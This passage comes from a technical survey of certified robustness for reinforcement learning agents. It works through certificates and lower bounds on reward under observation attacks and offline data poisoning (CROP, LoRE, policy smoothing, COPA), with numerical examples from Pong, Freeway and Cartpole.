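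Chance events cause a different problem, because a recorded episode is only one of many ways the game could go, and another run may pass through states without certificates. Random starting positions have the same effect, and Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical to check them all. Wu and colleagues use a version of the Atari games in which a random seed, set at the beginning, fixes every chance event. Their search for a lower bound on the return, described below, therefore covers only one starting position and one sequence of chance events.

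Sampling can extend a weaker form of the guarantee to other starts. Zhang and colleagues' Pong agent scored the maximum of 21 in all 50 test episodes, with a certificate at every frame. If the 50 starts were independent draws, we can be 95% confident that at least 94.2% of all starts lead to a fully certified episode with a score of 21, because 0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. The attacker cannot lower the score in those episodes. Even if it turned all the others into defeats by 21 points, the mean score would be at least 0.942 × 21 − 0.058 × 21 ≈ 18.6. Zhang and colleagues do not report this figure, but their data support it.

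Certificates based on sampling can also be wrong. If each of 200 certificates holds with probability 95%, independently of the others, the probability that they all hold is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. On Cartpole, Kumar and colleagues require 99.975% confidence at each step, which raises the probability that all 200 hold to at least 95%. With 10,000 noisy copies of each observation, this stricter requirement increases the sampling margin on the averaged Q-values only from 1.2% of their range to 2.0%.

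### Searching every trajectory the attacker could cause

For steps without a certificate, Zhang and colleagues describe a brute-force method that plays the game once for every combination of actions the attacker could cause and takes the lowest return. With m possible actions at each of n uncertified steps, there are mⁿ combinations. (Their appendix prints nᵐ, but two actions at three steps give 8 combinations, not 9.) Two possible actions at 20 steps give 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 trajectories. Averaging over noise in CROP takes at least two seconds per observation, so processing just one observation from each trajectory would take at least 24 days.

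Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2020 that certifying an agent's total reward was infeasible for most tasks. A year later, Wu and colleagues did so for short episodes using CROP-LoRE, a more efficient search.

LoRE first works out which actions an attacker could cause in a given state. Let q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on be the averaged Q-values of the actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and sorted from highest to lowest. The action in place k + 1 cannot overtake the best one as long as the perturbation is smaller than

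r⁽ᵏ⁾ = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q_{k+1})].

For any ε below r⁽ᵏ⁾, the agent's choice must therefore be one of the top k actions. With k = 1 this is the ordinary certified radius. If we add a third action with q₃ = 0.3 to the earlier example, where q₁ = 0.8, q₂ = 0.6 and σ = 0.5, then r⁽¹⁾ is 0.147 and r⁽²⁾ is 0.34. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 cannot change the agent's action. With 0.2 it might make the agent choose the runner-up, and with 0.4 it might make the agent choose any of the three. The top k actions may include some that no real perturbation can produce, which can make the final floor too low but never too high. If sampling cannot separate an action's value from the best action's value, the search counts that action as possible under any budget.

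The search then builds a tree of trajectories. Its root is the starting state, every other node is a state that the game could reach, and each possible action adds a branch. LoRE follows one branch until the game ends or reaches the chosen horizon, then goes back and follows the next. This requires only a simulator that can return to an earlier state, not a formula for the environment's dynamics. Once the tree for a given ε is complete, the lowest return among its end points is the certified lower bound on total reward.

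Raising the budget ε adds branches to the search tree only at certain values. Whenever the search excludes an action because its radius is too large, it puts the action and its radius into a priority queue, which releases the entry with the smallest radius first. The smallest radius in the queue is the next budget at which the tree can change. The search raises ε to this value, explores the new branch and records the new floor. The output is a step function that gives a floor for every budget up to a chosen limit.

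LoRE keeps the search tree smaller in two ways. If rewards are never negative, it prunes, or stops extending, any partial trajectory whose total reward has already reached the lowest total among the complete ones, because that trajectory cannot lower the floor. It also stores earlier results to avoid repeating work.

### A three-step example

In an example game, an agent collects coins over three steps and has two actions in each state. The table lists the coins each action earns and the state it leads to. The attacker can make the agent take the other action once its budget reaches the radius.

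| Step | State | Preferred action | Other action | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 coins, to B | 0 coins, to C | 0.30 |
| 2 | B | 2 coins, to D | 1 coin, to E | 0.10 |
| 2 | C | 1 coin, to F | 0 coins, to G | 0.20 |
| 3 | D | 2 coins | 1 coin | 0.25 |
| 3 | E | 2 coins | 0 coins | 0.15 |
| 3 | F | 2 coins | 0 coins | 0.40 |
| 3 | G | 1 coin | 0 coins | 0.35 |

Without an attack, the agent goes through A, B and D and collects 6 coins. The queue then holds the other actions at B (0.10), D (0.25) and A (0.30). The search removes them in this order and adds entries as it discovers new states.

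| ε reaches | What the search does | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Follows A, B, D and finds 2 + 2 + 2 | 6 |
| 0.10 | Goes from B to E and finds 2 + 1 + 2 | 5 |
| 0.15 | Takes the other action at E and finds 2 + 1 + 0 | 3 |
| 0.25 | Prunes the other action at D, since the agent already has 4 coins there | 3 |
| 0.30 | Goes from A to C, then on to both F and G, and finds 0 + 0 + 1 through G | 1 |
| 0.35 | Takes the other action at G and finds 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |

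The all-steps condition guarantees 6 coins for budgets below 0.10 and nothing above that. The search shows that an attacker with a budget below 0.15 can take away only one coin.

The drop from 5 to 3 shows why the action certification rate is a poor guide to the return. The rate is the same at 0.10 and 0.15, because two of the three states on the unattacked path have certificates at both. The extra loss happens at E, which the agent never visits without an attack.

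LoRE handles only a per-step budget, but the same tree could also work for an episode budget. To reduce the agent's total to 3 coins, the attacker must change the action at both B and E, which takes a combined perturbation of at least √(0.10² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.18. The floor would therefore stay at 5 coins until the episode budget reached 0.18.

### Results on Freeway and Pong

Wu and colleagues ran the search over 200 steps of each game. To test how tight the lower bounds on total reward were, they also attacked the agents from the same starting state, using a 10-step gradient search at every game step.

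RadialRL had the highest floors in Freeway, followed by the agents that Zhang and colleagues trained with the relaxation and with gradient search. An agent scores a point each time it crosses the road, so a floor of 3 guarantees at least three crossings. Under large budgets, more noise usually gave a higher floor, but Wu and colleagues report exceptions.

| Agent | ε | Floor with less noise | Floor with more noise |
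|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with relaxation | 0.001 | 3 (σ = 0.005) | 1 (large σ) |
| RadialRL | 1.2 | 2 (σ = 0.75) | 1 (σ = 1.0) |
| RadialRL | 1.5 | 1 (σ = 1.5) | 0 (σ = 4.0) |

A perturbation of size 1.2, spread evenly over an 84 × 84 image, changes each pixel by 3.6 grey levels. Guaranteeing two crossings under such an attack is a meaningful result, though the guarantee covers only one start and 200 steps.

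Over a wide range of budgets, the return under attack equaled the floor. No tighter floor is possible at those budgets, because the attack lowered the return to that value and the search proved that it can fall no further. However, some agents with the same return under attack had very different floors.

In Pong, the agent that Zhang and colleagues trained with the relaxation did best, but floors above zero appeared only with little noise and small budgets. Pruning requires rewards that are never negative, so Wu and colleagues scored a lost ball as zero instead of a negative number. A floor of zero therefore guarantees nothing. A point takes about 80 frames in the rallies they show, so 200 steps contain only two or three points to guarantee. The idle frames probably make this worse, because the tree branches there even under tiny budgets, although most of these branches don't affect the score.

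Running times ranged from a few hours to four or five days. In the worst case they grow exponentially, and Wu and colleagues advise against LoRE for long episodes or large sets of actions. Cartpole and a driving simulation give rewards at nearly every step, so all trajectories earn reward at a similar pace and pruning can rarely stop one before its last few steps. Wu and colleagues therefore searched only 10 steps on these tasks, although a Cartpole episode can last 200. For Pong, they suggest compressing the steps in which the ball flies between the paddles. They also propose running attacks first, since an attack that achieves a low return lets the search prune every trajectory that has already earned more.

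The stated confidence is a weak point. If N is the largest number of explored states that the attacker might perturb, the result holds with probability (1 − α)ᴺ. With Wu and colleagues' α of 0.05, this is only 36% for N = 20. They expect N to be small because real attackers can usually perturb only a few steps, but their certificate is meant to cover an attacker who perturbs every step. A stricter α would again fix this. To cover a million states with a total risk of 5%, α must be 0.00000005, which widens the sampling margin to just 2.9% of the range. Someone would have to set the limit on the number of states before the search begins.

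### Bounding the lost value

A theorem by Zhang and colleagues avoids the search and allows random transitions and policies that choose actions at random. It uses the total variation distance D to measure how much an attack can change the probabilities of the agent's actions. D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If an attack changes the probabilities of "up" and "stay" from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, D is 0.2.

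Let V(s) be the policy's expected discounted return from state s without an attack, and Ṽ(s) its expected discounted return under the worst attack. The theorem states that

max [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ C · max D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)),

where the maximum on the left runs over all states s, and the one on the right over all s and all ŝ that the adversary may show in place of s. The constant is

C = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max |R|,

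where max |R| is the size of the largest possible reward or penalty in one step.

The printed constant is slightly too small, as a two-state game shows. In the good state, action a gives a reward of 1 and keeps the agent there, while action b gives −1 and leads to a bad state, where the agent stays and receives −1 at every step. The policy always picks a when it sees the good state, but picks it with probability 0.9 when it sees the bad one. With γ = 0.5, the good state has a value of 2 without an attack. If the adversary always shows the bad state instead, D is 0.1 and the value falls to 1.27. The loss of 0.73 exceeds the theorem's bound of 6 × 0.1 = 0.6.

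The proof leaves out a factor of 1/(1 − γ) in one term. Restoring it gives C = 2 max |R|/(1 − γ)², which allows a loss of 0.8 in the example. At the usual discount of γ = 0.99, the correction only raises C from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest reward.

A constant this large makes the bound very loose. The corrected bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that count towards the discounted return and equals 100 when γ = 0.99. The value itself can never vary by more than 2 max |R|/(1 − γ), so the bound is vacuous unless D is below 1 − γ. For γ = 0.99, this means that no attack in any state can shift the action probabilities by 0.01 or more.

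For a deep Q-network, D is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes. The theorem therefore gives a perfect guarantee if every state has an action certificate. It gives no useful guarantee if even one state lacks a certificate, no matter how rarely the agent visits that state.

Robots with continuous actions have a similar problem. Their action distributions with and without the attack overlap only if the policy adds noise to its actions, and with γ = 0.99 the attack may then shift the intended action by no more than about 2.5% of the noise's standard deviation. Zhang and colleagues consider it hard to turn their limit on the change in action into a lower bound on the return, except in the simplest tasks, such as balancing an inverted pendulum.

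The theorem's main use is in training. Zhang and colleagues could not compute the maximum over all states, so they added up the changes at sampled states and penalised the total. This penalty makes the policy more stable but does not certify its return.

In a small environment with known transition probabilities p(s′|s, a), one can compute the worst-case value exactly. Zhang and colleagues start from any guess for Ṽ and repeatedly replace it by

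Ṽ(s) ← min over ŝ of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σ_{s′} p(s′|s, a)[R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)].

Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge. In the two-state game, the good state's value converges to 1.27. The method stores one value per state instead of following each trajectory separately, so it handles chance events without multiplying trajectories as LoRE can. It also covers adaptive adversaries with a per-step budget. Because the policy is fixed, choosing perturbations is an ordinary decision problem for the adversary, and remembering past events cannot improve its best result. When the observations are Atari screens, there are far too many states for this method.

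### Teams of agents

Agents, such as robots that share a warehouse, often have to work together. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) certifies a separate l2 radius dₙ for each agent n's observation. Applying ordinary smoothing to the whole team would give every agent the same radius, which is inaccurate for most of them. To save computation, the method draws noisy samples for the joint policy instead of sampling separately for each agent.

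The certified radius for the team in a given state is the smallest individual one:

D = min(d₁, d₂, …, d_N).

If three agents have radii of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05, the team's radius is 0.05. If the attacker changes each agent's observation by no more than 0.05, the whole team acts as it would have without an attack.

With several agents, the all-steps condition must hold for every agent at every step. If each of five agents has a certificate at 99% of steps and failures are independent, the probability that all five have certificates at all 100 steps is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A trajectory search also grows faster. Two possible actions for each of five agents give 32 joint actions, so four steps produce 1,048,576 trajectories, as many as 20 steps with a single agent. Taking the smallest radius can also be needlessly strict, because the least robust agent may contribute little to the team's reward.

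### Attacks on the training data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded trajectories instead of interacting with the environment. An attacker who contributes to this collection can poison it with misleading trajectories without tampering with the agent's later observations. The attacker's budget is then K, the number of trajectories they may add or remove. Changing a trajectory counts as one removal and one addition.

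*COPA* (2022) was the first framework to certify agents against this threat. It offers three ways to combine several policies into one, each with a certificate for single actions and a lower bound on the return. In their basic form, such schemes divide the trajectories into groups by a fixed rule, train a separate policy on each group, and let the policies vote on every action. One added or removed trajectory affects only one group and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 35 of 50 policies vote "up" and 15 vote "stay". Each poisoned policy can narrow the gap of 20 votes by two, so nine poisoned trajectories cannot change the result, while ten could produce a tie.

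K now bounds the attack, as ε does for observation attacks. If K poisoned trajectories cannot change any action along a deterministic episode, the return stays the same. Otherwise, a search can follow every action that K changed votes could produce and take the lowest return.

The two kinds of budget accumulate differently. An observation attacker with a per-step budget gets a fresh ε at each step and can choose a new perturbation to suit the situation. A poisoner makes its choice once, before the episode starts, and must then live with the same corrupted policies at every step. Suppose five policies vote in three states and the attacker can corrupt one of them:

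| State | Policies that vote for the right action | Policies that vote for the wrong action |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 |
| Second | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
| Third | 1, 4, 5 | 2, 3 |

Each decision is vulnerable on its own, because one changed vote reverses a three-to-two majority. But no policy belongs to all three majorities, so the attacker can reverse at most two of the decisions. A search that treats each state separately includes the trajectory with three wrong actions, although no allowed attack can cause it, so its lower bound on total reward is valid but may be too low. However, a single poisoning attack can do damage in every episode the agent plays.

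*COPA* advises users to check that its assumptions about the attack fit their case. For a data set collected from outside contributors, users need to know roughly how many trajectories a single attacker could have supplied.

*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds its certificates for actions and returns on differential privacy instead. This technique, originally meant to protect personal data, adds randomness to training so that no single record can have much influence on the result. In its simplest form, adding or removing one trajectory changes the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^η, where a smaller η means stronger privacy. K trajectories can change it by a factor of at most e^{Kη}. If returns are never negative, the mean return J after poisoning is therefore at least

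e^{−Kη} · J(without poisoning).

With η = 0.01, for example, 50 poisoned trajectories can lower the mean return by at most 39%, and the guarantee stays above half the unpoisoned mean until 70 trajectories are poisoned. The horizon does not appear in the formula because the attacker influences only which policy training produces, and everything the policy does afterwards, including its response to chance events, follows from that. The mean is taken over training runs as well as episodes, so the formula gives no lower bound for a single trained agent. Stronger privacy also requires more randomness in training, which usually lowers the unpoisoned return on which the guarantee is based.

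## Certifying the total reward directly by adding noise

In Pong, an attacker can most easily change the agent's action at idle frames, but a guarantee built from action certificates requires the action to stay the same at those frames too. Kumar and colleagues avoid this problem with policy smoothing, which bounds only the return and allows an attack to change any number of actions.

### Allowing wrong moves

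A wrong move in Pong does little harm while the ball is far away, because the agent has time to correct it. Kumar and colleagues argue that a bound on the agent's chance of winning the point can therefore hold even if an attack changes how the paddle moves during those frames. Their attacker has a budget B for the whole episode and can save it for frames where a wrong move would do more harm.

Policy smoothing uses a noise-injected policy. At each step t, the agent draws fresh Gaussian noise Δₜ with standard deviation σ, adds it to the observation oₜ and acts on the result:

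action at step t = π(oₜ + Δₜ).

The network runs once per step, as it would without a defence, while CROP's noise-averaged policy needs 10,000 runs per step. If the agent stores past frames, each frame keeps the noise it received on arrival. The agent also trains on noisy images so that it learns to play from them.

The certificate starts from p, the probability that the agent succeeds when nobody attacks it. Success can be any yes-or-no outcome of an episode, such as winning the point or collecting more than 100 points of reward. The task is to work out how far an attacker with budget B can lower p.

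### Why the classifier's formula does not carry over

If the attacker had to fix all its perturbations before the episode, the argument by Cohen and colleagues would be enough. One could join the noise from all T steps into a single long vector, and the attack would shift the centre of the noise distribution by a distance of at most B without changing its shape.

An adaptive adversary can change the shape of the distribution of noisy observations, as in the two-step episode that Kumar and colleagues describe. For example, suppose each observation is a single number with a true value of 0, and σ = 1 and B = 1. The agent goes up at the first step if its noisy observation is above zero, and down otherwise. The adversary adds 0.6 to the first observation, then adds 0.8 to the second if the agent went up or subtracts 0.8 if it went down. Either way, the combined perturbation is √(0.6² + 0.8²)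 = 1, which is within the budget B.

If we plot the first noisy observation on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical axis, many episodes without an attack produce a round cloud of points. Under the attack, the right half of the cloud moves up and the left half moves down. No single shift turns the round cloud into this shape, so the classifier's proof does not apply.

### The proof

The proof shows that the worst case for a classifier is still the worst case here, even though an attack can give the noise distribution a complicated shape. It uses the full record of an episode, which contains every state, observation and action, and the total offset added to each observation. The offset at step t is uₜ = δₜ + Δₜ, where δₜ is the attacker's perturbation and Δₜ is the agent's noise. When the attacker chooses δₜ, it knows the record so far and the current state, but not the noise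 that the agent is about to draw.

**Removing the attacker's randomness.** An attacker might choose its perturbations partly at random. Suppose it flips a fair coin between two perturbations, and the agent would win 70% of the time after one and 50% after the other. The agent then has a 60% chance of winning. Always choosing the second perturbation would reduce that chance to 50%, so the attacker has no need to randomize. Kumar and colleagues repeat this replacement at each step to get a deterministic adversary that does at least as much harm as the original, with each perturbation determined by the record so far.

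**Finding the worst-case agent.** The proof assumes only that the agent succeeds with probability p without an attack, so it has to cover every set of successful records with this total probability. By a lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, the attack does the most damage if the agent succeeds in exactly those records whose probability under attack is lowest relative to their probability without it.

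Suppose there are four possible records, each with probability 0.25 without an attack, and the attack changes their probabilities to 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. An agent that succeeds in two of the four has a success probability of p = 0.5 without the attack. In the worst case, it succeeds only in the first two, and the attack lowers its success probability to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.

**Comparing the two probabilities.** To apply the lemma, one needs the ratio between a record's probability density with the attack and its density without it. Given the same record so far, the game and the agent respond in the same way whether or not there is an attacker. Their contributions to the ratio therefore cancel, and only the noise remains. An attacker with some budget left at the last step can enlarge its final perturbation until the combined size is exactly B, and Kumar and colleagues prove that this never raises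 the worst-case success probability. For such an attacker, the Gaussian formula gives

ln(ratio) = (S − B²/2)/σ², with S = u₁·δ₁ + u₂·δ₂ + … + u_T·δ_T.

Here uₜ·δₜ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. S is large if the offsets mostly point in the directions the attacker pushed. Since everything else in the formula is constant, the worst-case agent succeeds when S is below some cut-off and fails above it.

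In the two-step example, S is 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂ if the agent goes up and 0.6u₁ − 0.8u₂ if it goes down. Without an attack, u₁ and u₂ are independent normal draws, and the sign in front of u₂ doesn't affect the distribution of S, which has variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1 in both cases. If an attacker instead used the whole budget on the first step, adding 1 to the first observation, S would be u₁, which has the same distribution when there is no attack. The adaptive attack moves the two halves of the cloud apart, but does no more damage to its worst-case agent than the first-step attack does to its own.

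The general proof works backwards from the last step. Suppose the record is fixed up to some step j and the attacker divides its remaining budget between steps j and j + 1. The rest of the attack is then an ordinary shift, and a flat boundary separates success from failure. The success probability depends only on the distance from the centre of the noise to this boundary, which depends on the size of the remaining perturbation but not its direction. Moving the whole perturbation to the first coordinate of step j therefore leaves the worst-case probability unchanged. By the same argument, the perturbation can then be moved to step j − 1, and so on, until the entire budget is on the first coordinate of the first observation, which in Pong would be one pixel of the first frame.

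Kumar and colleagues call this result the adaptive Neyman–Pearson lemma. What remains is a problem with one variable. The worst-case agent succeeds if the first coordinate of u₁ is at most σΦ⁻¹(p), which happens with probability p when there is no attack. The attack raises this coordinate by B, which gives

P(success under attack) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ).

The certified lower bound on total reward is therefore the same whether the attacker reacts to earlier noise or fixes every perturbation in advance. In an actual game, reacting may still let the attacker reduce the reward much further, but never below this bound.

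The proof makes no assumption about the network and covers agents that see only part of the state. Unlike the all-steps condition, it also allows chance events. However, it assumes that the attacker doesn't know the current noise when choosing a perturbation. An attacker that could predict the output of the agent's random number generator could cancel the noise exactly or push the observation just far enough to change the action, and the guarantee would no longer hold.

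### What the formula gives

Consider an agent that wins 95% of its points in shortened Pong. Since Φ⁻¹(0.95) ≈ 1.645, the floors for two budgets are:

- For B/σ = 1, Φ(1.645 − 1) = Φ(0.645) ≈ 0.74.
- For B/σ = 2, Φ(1.645 − 2) = Φ(−0.355) ≈ 0.36.

If the attacker's budget equals σ, the agent still wins at least 74% of its points. If the budget is 2σ, it wins at least 36%, which is still better than the worst possible result. The agent's guarantee weakens gradually as the budget grows, whereas a classifier with the same p has no guarantee beyond its certified radius of 1.645σ, because its answer depends on a majority.

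In practice, p is estimated from test episodes. If the agent wins 9,500 of 10,000, the 95% lower limit for p is about 0.946, and using it instead of 0.95 lowers the floor at B/σ = 1 from 0.74 to 0.73. Sampling matters more for very good agents. An agent that wins all 10,000 episodes has a lower limit of about 0.9997, so its floor drops below one half at B ≈ 3.4σ, the largest value any agent can reach with 10,000 episodes.

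Larger budgets therefore need more noise, which makes the game harder to play. Suppose an agent wins 99% of its points with σ = 0.2, and another, trained for heavier noise, wins 90% with σ = 0.4. The first agent has the higher floor against a budget of 0.2 (91% versus 78%), but the lower floor against a budget of 0.6 (25% versus 41%). At a given noise level, one set of test episodes gives the floor for every budget, but each noise level needs its own set. Whoever deploys the agent also has to choose σ before knowing how strong the attacker will be.

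### From the chance of success to the mean return

In Freeway, the return is the number of road crossings, so no single success probability describes how well the agent does. Kumar and colleagues handle this by treating each threshold as a separate success event. For returns that are never negative, the mean is

mean return = ∫₀^∞ P(return > x) dx.

When the return is a whole number, this integral is the sum of the probabilities that the return is at least 1, at least 2, and so on. The theorem gives a lower bound on each probability, and the sum of these bounds is a lower bound on the mean return. The following table shows this calculation for an invented agent that makes at most three crossings.

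| Event | Probability without an attack | Floor for B/σ = 0.5 | Floor for B/σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 crossing | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| At least 2 crossings | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| At least 3 crossings | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Mean return | 2.49 | 2.15 | 1.75 |

If returns can be negative, the formula also subtracts the integral of P(return ≤ x) over all x below zero. The attacker wants to raise these probabilities, but by the same proof it can raise a probability q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + B/σ).

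The probabilities in the second column are themselves estimates. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error of all of them together. If an agent plays m episodes, then with probability at least 1 − α the observed share of episodes with a return of at most x is within

√(ln(2/α) / 2m)

of the true probability, for every x at once. With 10,000 episodes and α = 0.05, this margin is 0.0136. Subtracting it from each probability in the example lowers the floor for B/σ = 1 from 1.75 to 1.64. The number of thresholds doesn't matter, because one margin covers them all.

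The disadvantage is that the margin has the same width everywhere, so it is wider than necessary for events that almost always happen. A good Cartpole agent nearly always survives the early steps, so Kumar and colleagues also tried estimating the reward at each step separately. Suppose an agent keeps the pole up for all 200 steps in each of 10,000 episodes. With the common margin, the lower bound on the probability of success at each step is only 0.986, which for B/σ = 1 gives a lower bound of about 177 on the return. Separate estimates at 99.975% confidence raise the bound on each probability to 0.9992 and the bound on the return to about 197. This improvement comes entirely from the statistics, since the agent and the theorem are unchanged.

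The theorem can also bound a percentile of the return instead of the mean. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) uses it to show that, for agents protected by smoothing, the return at percentile p under attack is at least the return at percentile Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ) without an attack. For the median and B/σ = 1, the percentile without an attack is Φ(−1) ≈ 0.16. If the 16th percentile return without an attack is 120, the median return under attack is therefore at least about 120.

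### What it means that the bound is tight

Kumar and colleagues prove that no better formula exists by giving a one-step game in which an attack reaches the floor exactly. The agent picks the rewarded action if the first coordinate of its noisy observation is at most σΦ⁻¹(p) above the true value, and otherwise picks an action that earns nothing.

Let the true value be 0, σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95. The cut-off is then 0.82, and the agent gets the reward in 95% of episodes. If the attacker adds 0.5 to the observation, the agent gets the reward only when the noise is below 0.32, which happens in 74% of episodes, the floor for B/σ = 1. A formula that used only p, σ and B and gave a floor of 75% would be wrong for this game.

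The floor on the mean is tight in the same sense. In a game with several cut-offs, where the reward drops a little each time the noisy observation passes one, a single shift lowers the probability of reaching each reward level as far as the theorem allows. So no higher floor is valid if all one knows about the agent and the game is the exact distribution of the return. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) describes the threshold method as a special case of its own bound and reports higher floors on Cartpole and Freeway. Such gains must come from how a method handles thresholds and samples.

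Even though the bound is tight, an attacker may not be able to push a given agent down to its floor. In the one-step game, the entire reward depends on one number that the attacker can change. In Pong, changing one pixel in the first frame of a rally would probably have almost no effect, and the agent would have about 100 further steps to recover. Using the whole budget on one coordinate of the first observation is a way to calculate a floor that holds against every attack. Kumar and colleagues stress that it is not, in general, the strongest attack.

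A Pong agent might still get a better certificate from a method that uses the network's weights, or the fact that most pixels hardly affect the score. The difference between the worst-case game and the real one is greatest in games made up of nearly separate rounds. For a full game of Pong to 21 points, the noise-based method produced no useful lower bound on total reward.

### Results on four tasks

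Kumar and colleagues tested policy smoothing on the following tasks.

| Task | Length | Return | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | Up to 200 steps | One point per step | Discrete |
| Shortened Pong | About 100 steps | 1 for a win, 0 for a loss | Discrete |
| Freeway, on its hard setting | 250 steps | Number of crossings | Discrete |
| Mountain Car | Up to 999 steps | 1 if the car reaches its destination, otherwise 0 | Continuous |

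The continuous actions in Mountain Car rule out action certificates, but policy smoothing only needs to know how often the car arrives.

For each noise level, the researchers ran 10,000 episodes without an attacker and computed lower bounds on the mean return with 95% confidence. The Atari games included random "stickiness" in the agent's actions. Without this randomness, an agent could memorise a winning sequence and ignore the screen. It would then get a perfect certificate because no observation attack could affect it, but that certificate would be worthless in any other setting.

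For comparison, they also attacked undefended agents. At each frame, their attack on Q-networks finds the actions that the network rates well below the best one, then searches for a small perturbation that makes the agent choose one of them. It stops as soon as the choice changes and saves the rest of the budget. If there are no such actions, or the search finds no perturbation that works, it leaves the frame unchanged. They tried several definitions of "well below" for each task and reported the lowest mean return at each budget, usually over 1,000 episodes.

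In shortened Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agents' certified floors were higher than the undefended agents' scores under attack. This is a strong result because the floors hold against every attack within the budget, while each undefended agent's score comes from just one attack. The attacks also harmed the undefended agents in Freeway and Mountain Car, but Kumar and colleagues do not claim that the floors exceeded those agents' scores under attack.

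The comparison depends on how fragile the ordinary agent is. In Cartpole, a single observation contains the complete state, but the agents in the main experiment used the last five. Kumar and colleagues also trained agents that saw only one. Without a defence, the five-observation agent was much more vulnerable, probably because its network was more complex and had 20 inputs instead of 4. Part of smoothing's advantage in the main experiment therefore comes from comparing it with a more fragile agent. But when the perturbation was large, the certified floor also beat the ordinary agent's score under attack in the one-observation version, so the result doesn't depend only on using five observations. With small budgets the comparison is less favourable to smoothing, since the ordinary agent plays without noise and the attacker can do little to it.

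The method takes little computation compared with a trajectory search. An episode of shortened Pong took less than half a second on one graphics card, so 10,000 episodes took a little over an hour. Freeway took almost four hours. Training each Freeway agent took longer, about 14 hours, and was so unstable that the researchers trained five agents at each noise level and kept the best.

### How low can an attack really push a smoothed agent?

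Kumar and colleagues attacked the smoothed agents with a method taken from work on smoothed classifiers. It estimates the average Q-values over 128 noise draws and searches for a perturbation that gives a bad action the highest average. Under this attack, the agents' total reward stayed far above the certified lower bounds.

An obvious weakness of this approach is that a noise-injected agent acts on a single draw of noise, while a smoothed classifier answers according to an average. An attack can change the classifier's answer by shifting that average far enough. But Kumar and colleagues point out that even if an attack makes a bad action best on average, the agent may still choose the right one, depending on the noise it draws.

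The attack makes this worse by stopping as soon as the average no longer favours the right action, when single draws may still favour it about half the time. The agent then draws new noise for the next frame and often gets another chance to reach the ball. An attack that used more of its budget on a few critical frames, or one trained directly to lower the agent's winning rate, might do much more damage. The high scores under this attack are therefore weak evidence that the floors are too low.

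## Tighter bounds from the distribution of total rewards

Policy smoothing runs thousands of noisy episodes without an attacker and uses their returns to compute a lower bound on total reward under attack. CROP and ReCePS use different formulas but can start from the same returns of a noise-injected policy. When they do, any difference between their bounds comes from the mathematics or the statistics, not the agent.

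### CROP's bounds on the mean and on a percentile

The part of CROP called GRE gives two bounds for an attacker with a per-step budget ε. Wu and colleagues first bound the mean:

mean return under attack ≥ mean return without an attack − (J_max − J_min) √(2/π) · ε√T/σ.

J_max and J_min are the highest and lowest returns the game's specification allows. The bound holds because noise blurs the effect of a perturbation, so the mean return cannot change abruptly as the perturbation grows. The proof puts an upper limit on the rate of this change and multiplies that limit by ε√T, the largest possible combined size of the perturbations.

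Suppose an agent always collects between 18 and 22 points, with a mean of 20, in a game where scores can range from 0 to 40. If ε√T is half of σ, the bound subtracts 40 × 0.80 × 0.5 = 16 points and guarantees a mean of only 4.

One reason for this poor result is that the formula uses the range of the game instead of the range of the agent's returns. Another is that it assumes the fastest possible loss everywhere. A success probability near one half can fall quickly under attack, but one near 0.95 falls much more slowly at first. The constant is also twice as large as necessary. The proof multiplies the full range by the average absolute size of the noise, 0.80σ, although the return can be at the top of its range on only one side of the noise and at the bottom on the other. This halves the factor to about 0.40. For an agent that wins 95% of its points in shortened Pong, with ε√T = σ, the results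 are:

| Method | Certified winning rate |
|---|---|
| CROP's mean bound as printed | 0.15 |
| The same bound with the constant halved | 0.55 |
| Policy smoothing | 0.74 |

The other bound concerns a percentile. As with policy smoothing, the floor for percentile p is the return without an attack at the lower percentile

p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε√T/σ).

For the median of the 20-point agent, p′ is Φ(−0.5) ≈ 0.31. The agent's 31st percentile return without an attack is at least 18, so its median return under attack is also at least 18. The formula contains neither J_max nor J_min because the guarantee comes directly from the returns the agent achieved.

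A median of 18 and a mean of 4 are not directly comparable, since half of the episodes may fall below the median. Policy smoothing allows a fair comparison by applying the percentile formula at every threshold and adding up the results to get a lower bound on the mean. This bound is never lower than CROP's, because the probability that the total reward exceeds a given threshold between J_min and J_max falls by at most 0.40 · ε√T/σ, and adding these losses over the whole range gives CROP's bound with the halved constant.

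The percentile bound also needs a correction for sampling. With 10,000 episodes and ε√T = σ, the lower bound on the median is the 16th percentile, roughly the 1,587th lowest return in the sample. The true percentile could be lower than that return, so GRE would use about the 1,527th lowest for 95% confidence. Once ε√T exceeds about 3.4σ, even the lowest of the 10,000 returns might lie above the required percentile, so GRE gives no bound on the median.

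Wu and colleagues compared both bounds with the returns of agents under gradient attacks in Freeway and Pong. The median bound was much closer to these returns than the mean bound was. In Freeway, the best agent and the effect of noise were much the same as for CROP's action certificates. In Pong, both versions of Zhang and colleagues' agents had the best guarantees.

### Does CROP cover adaptive attackers?

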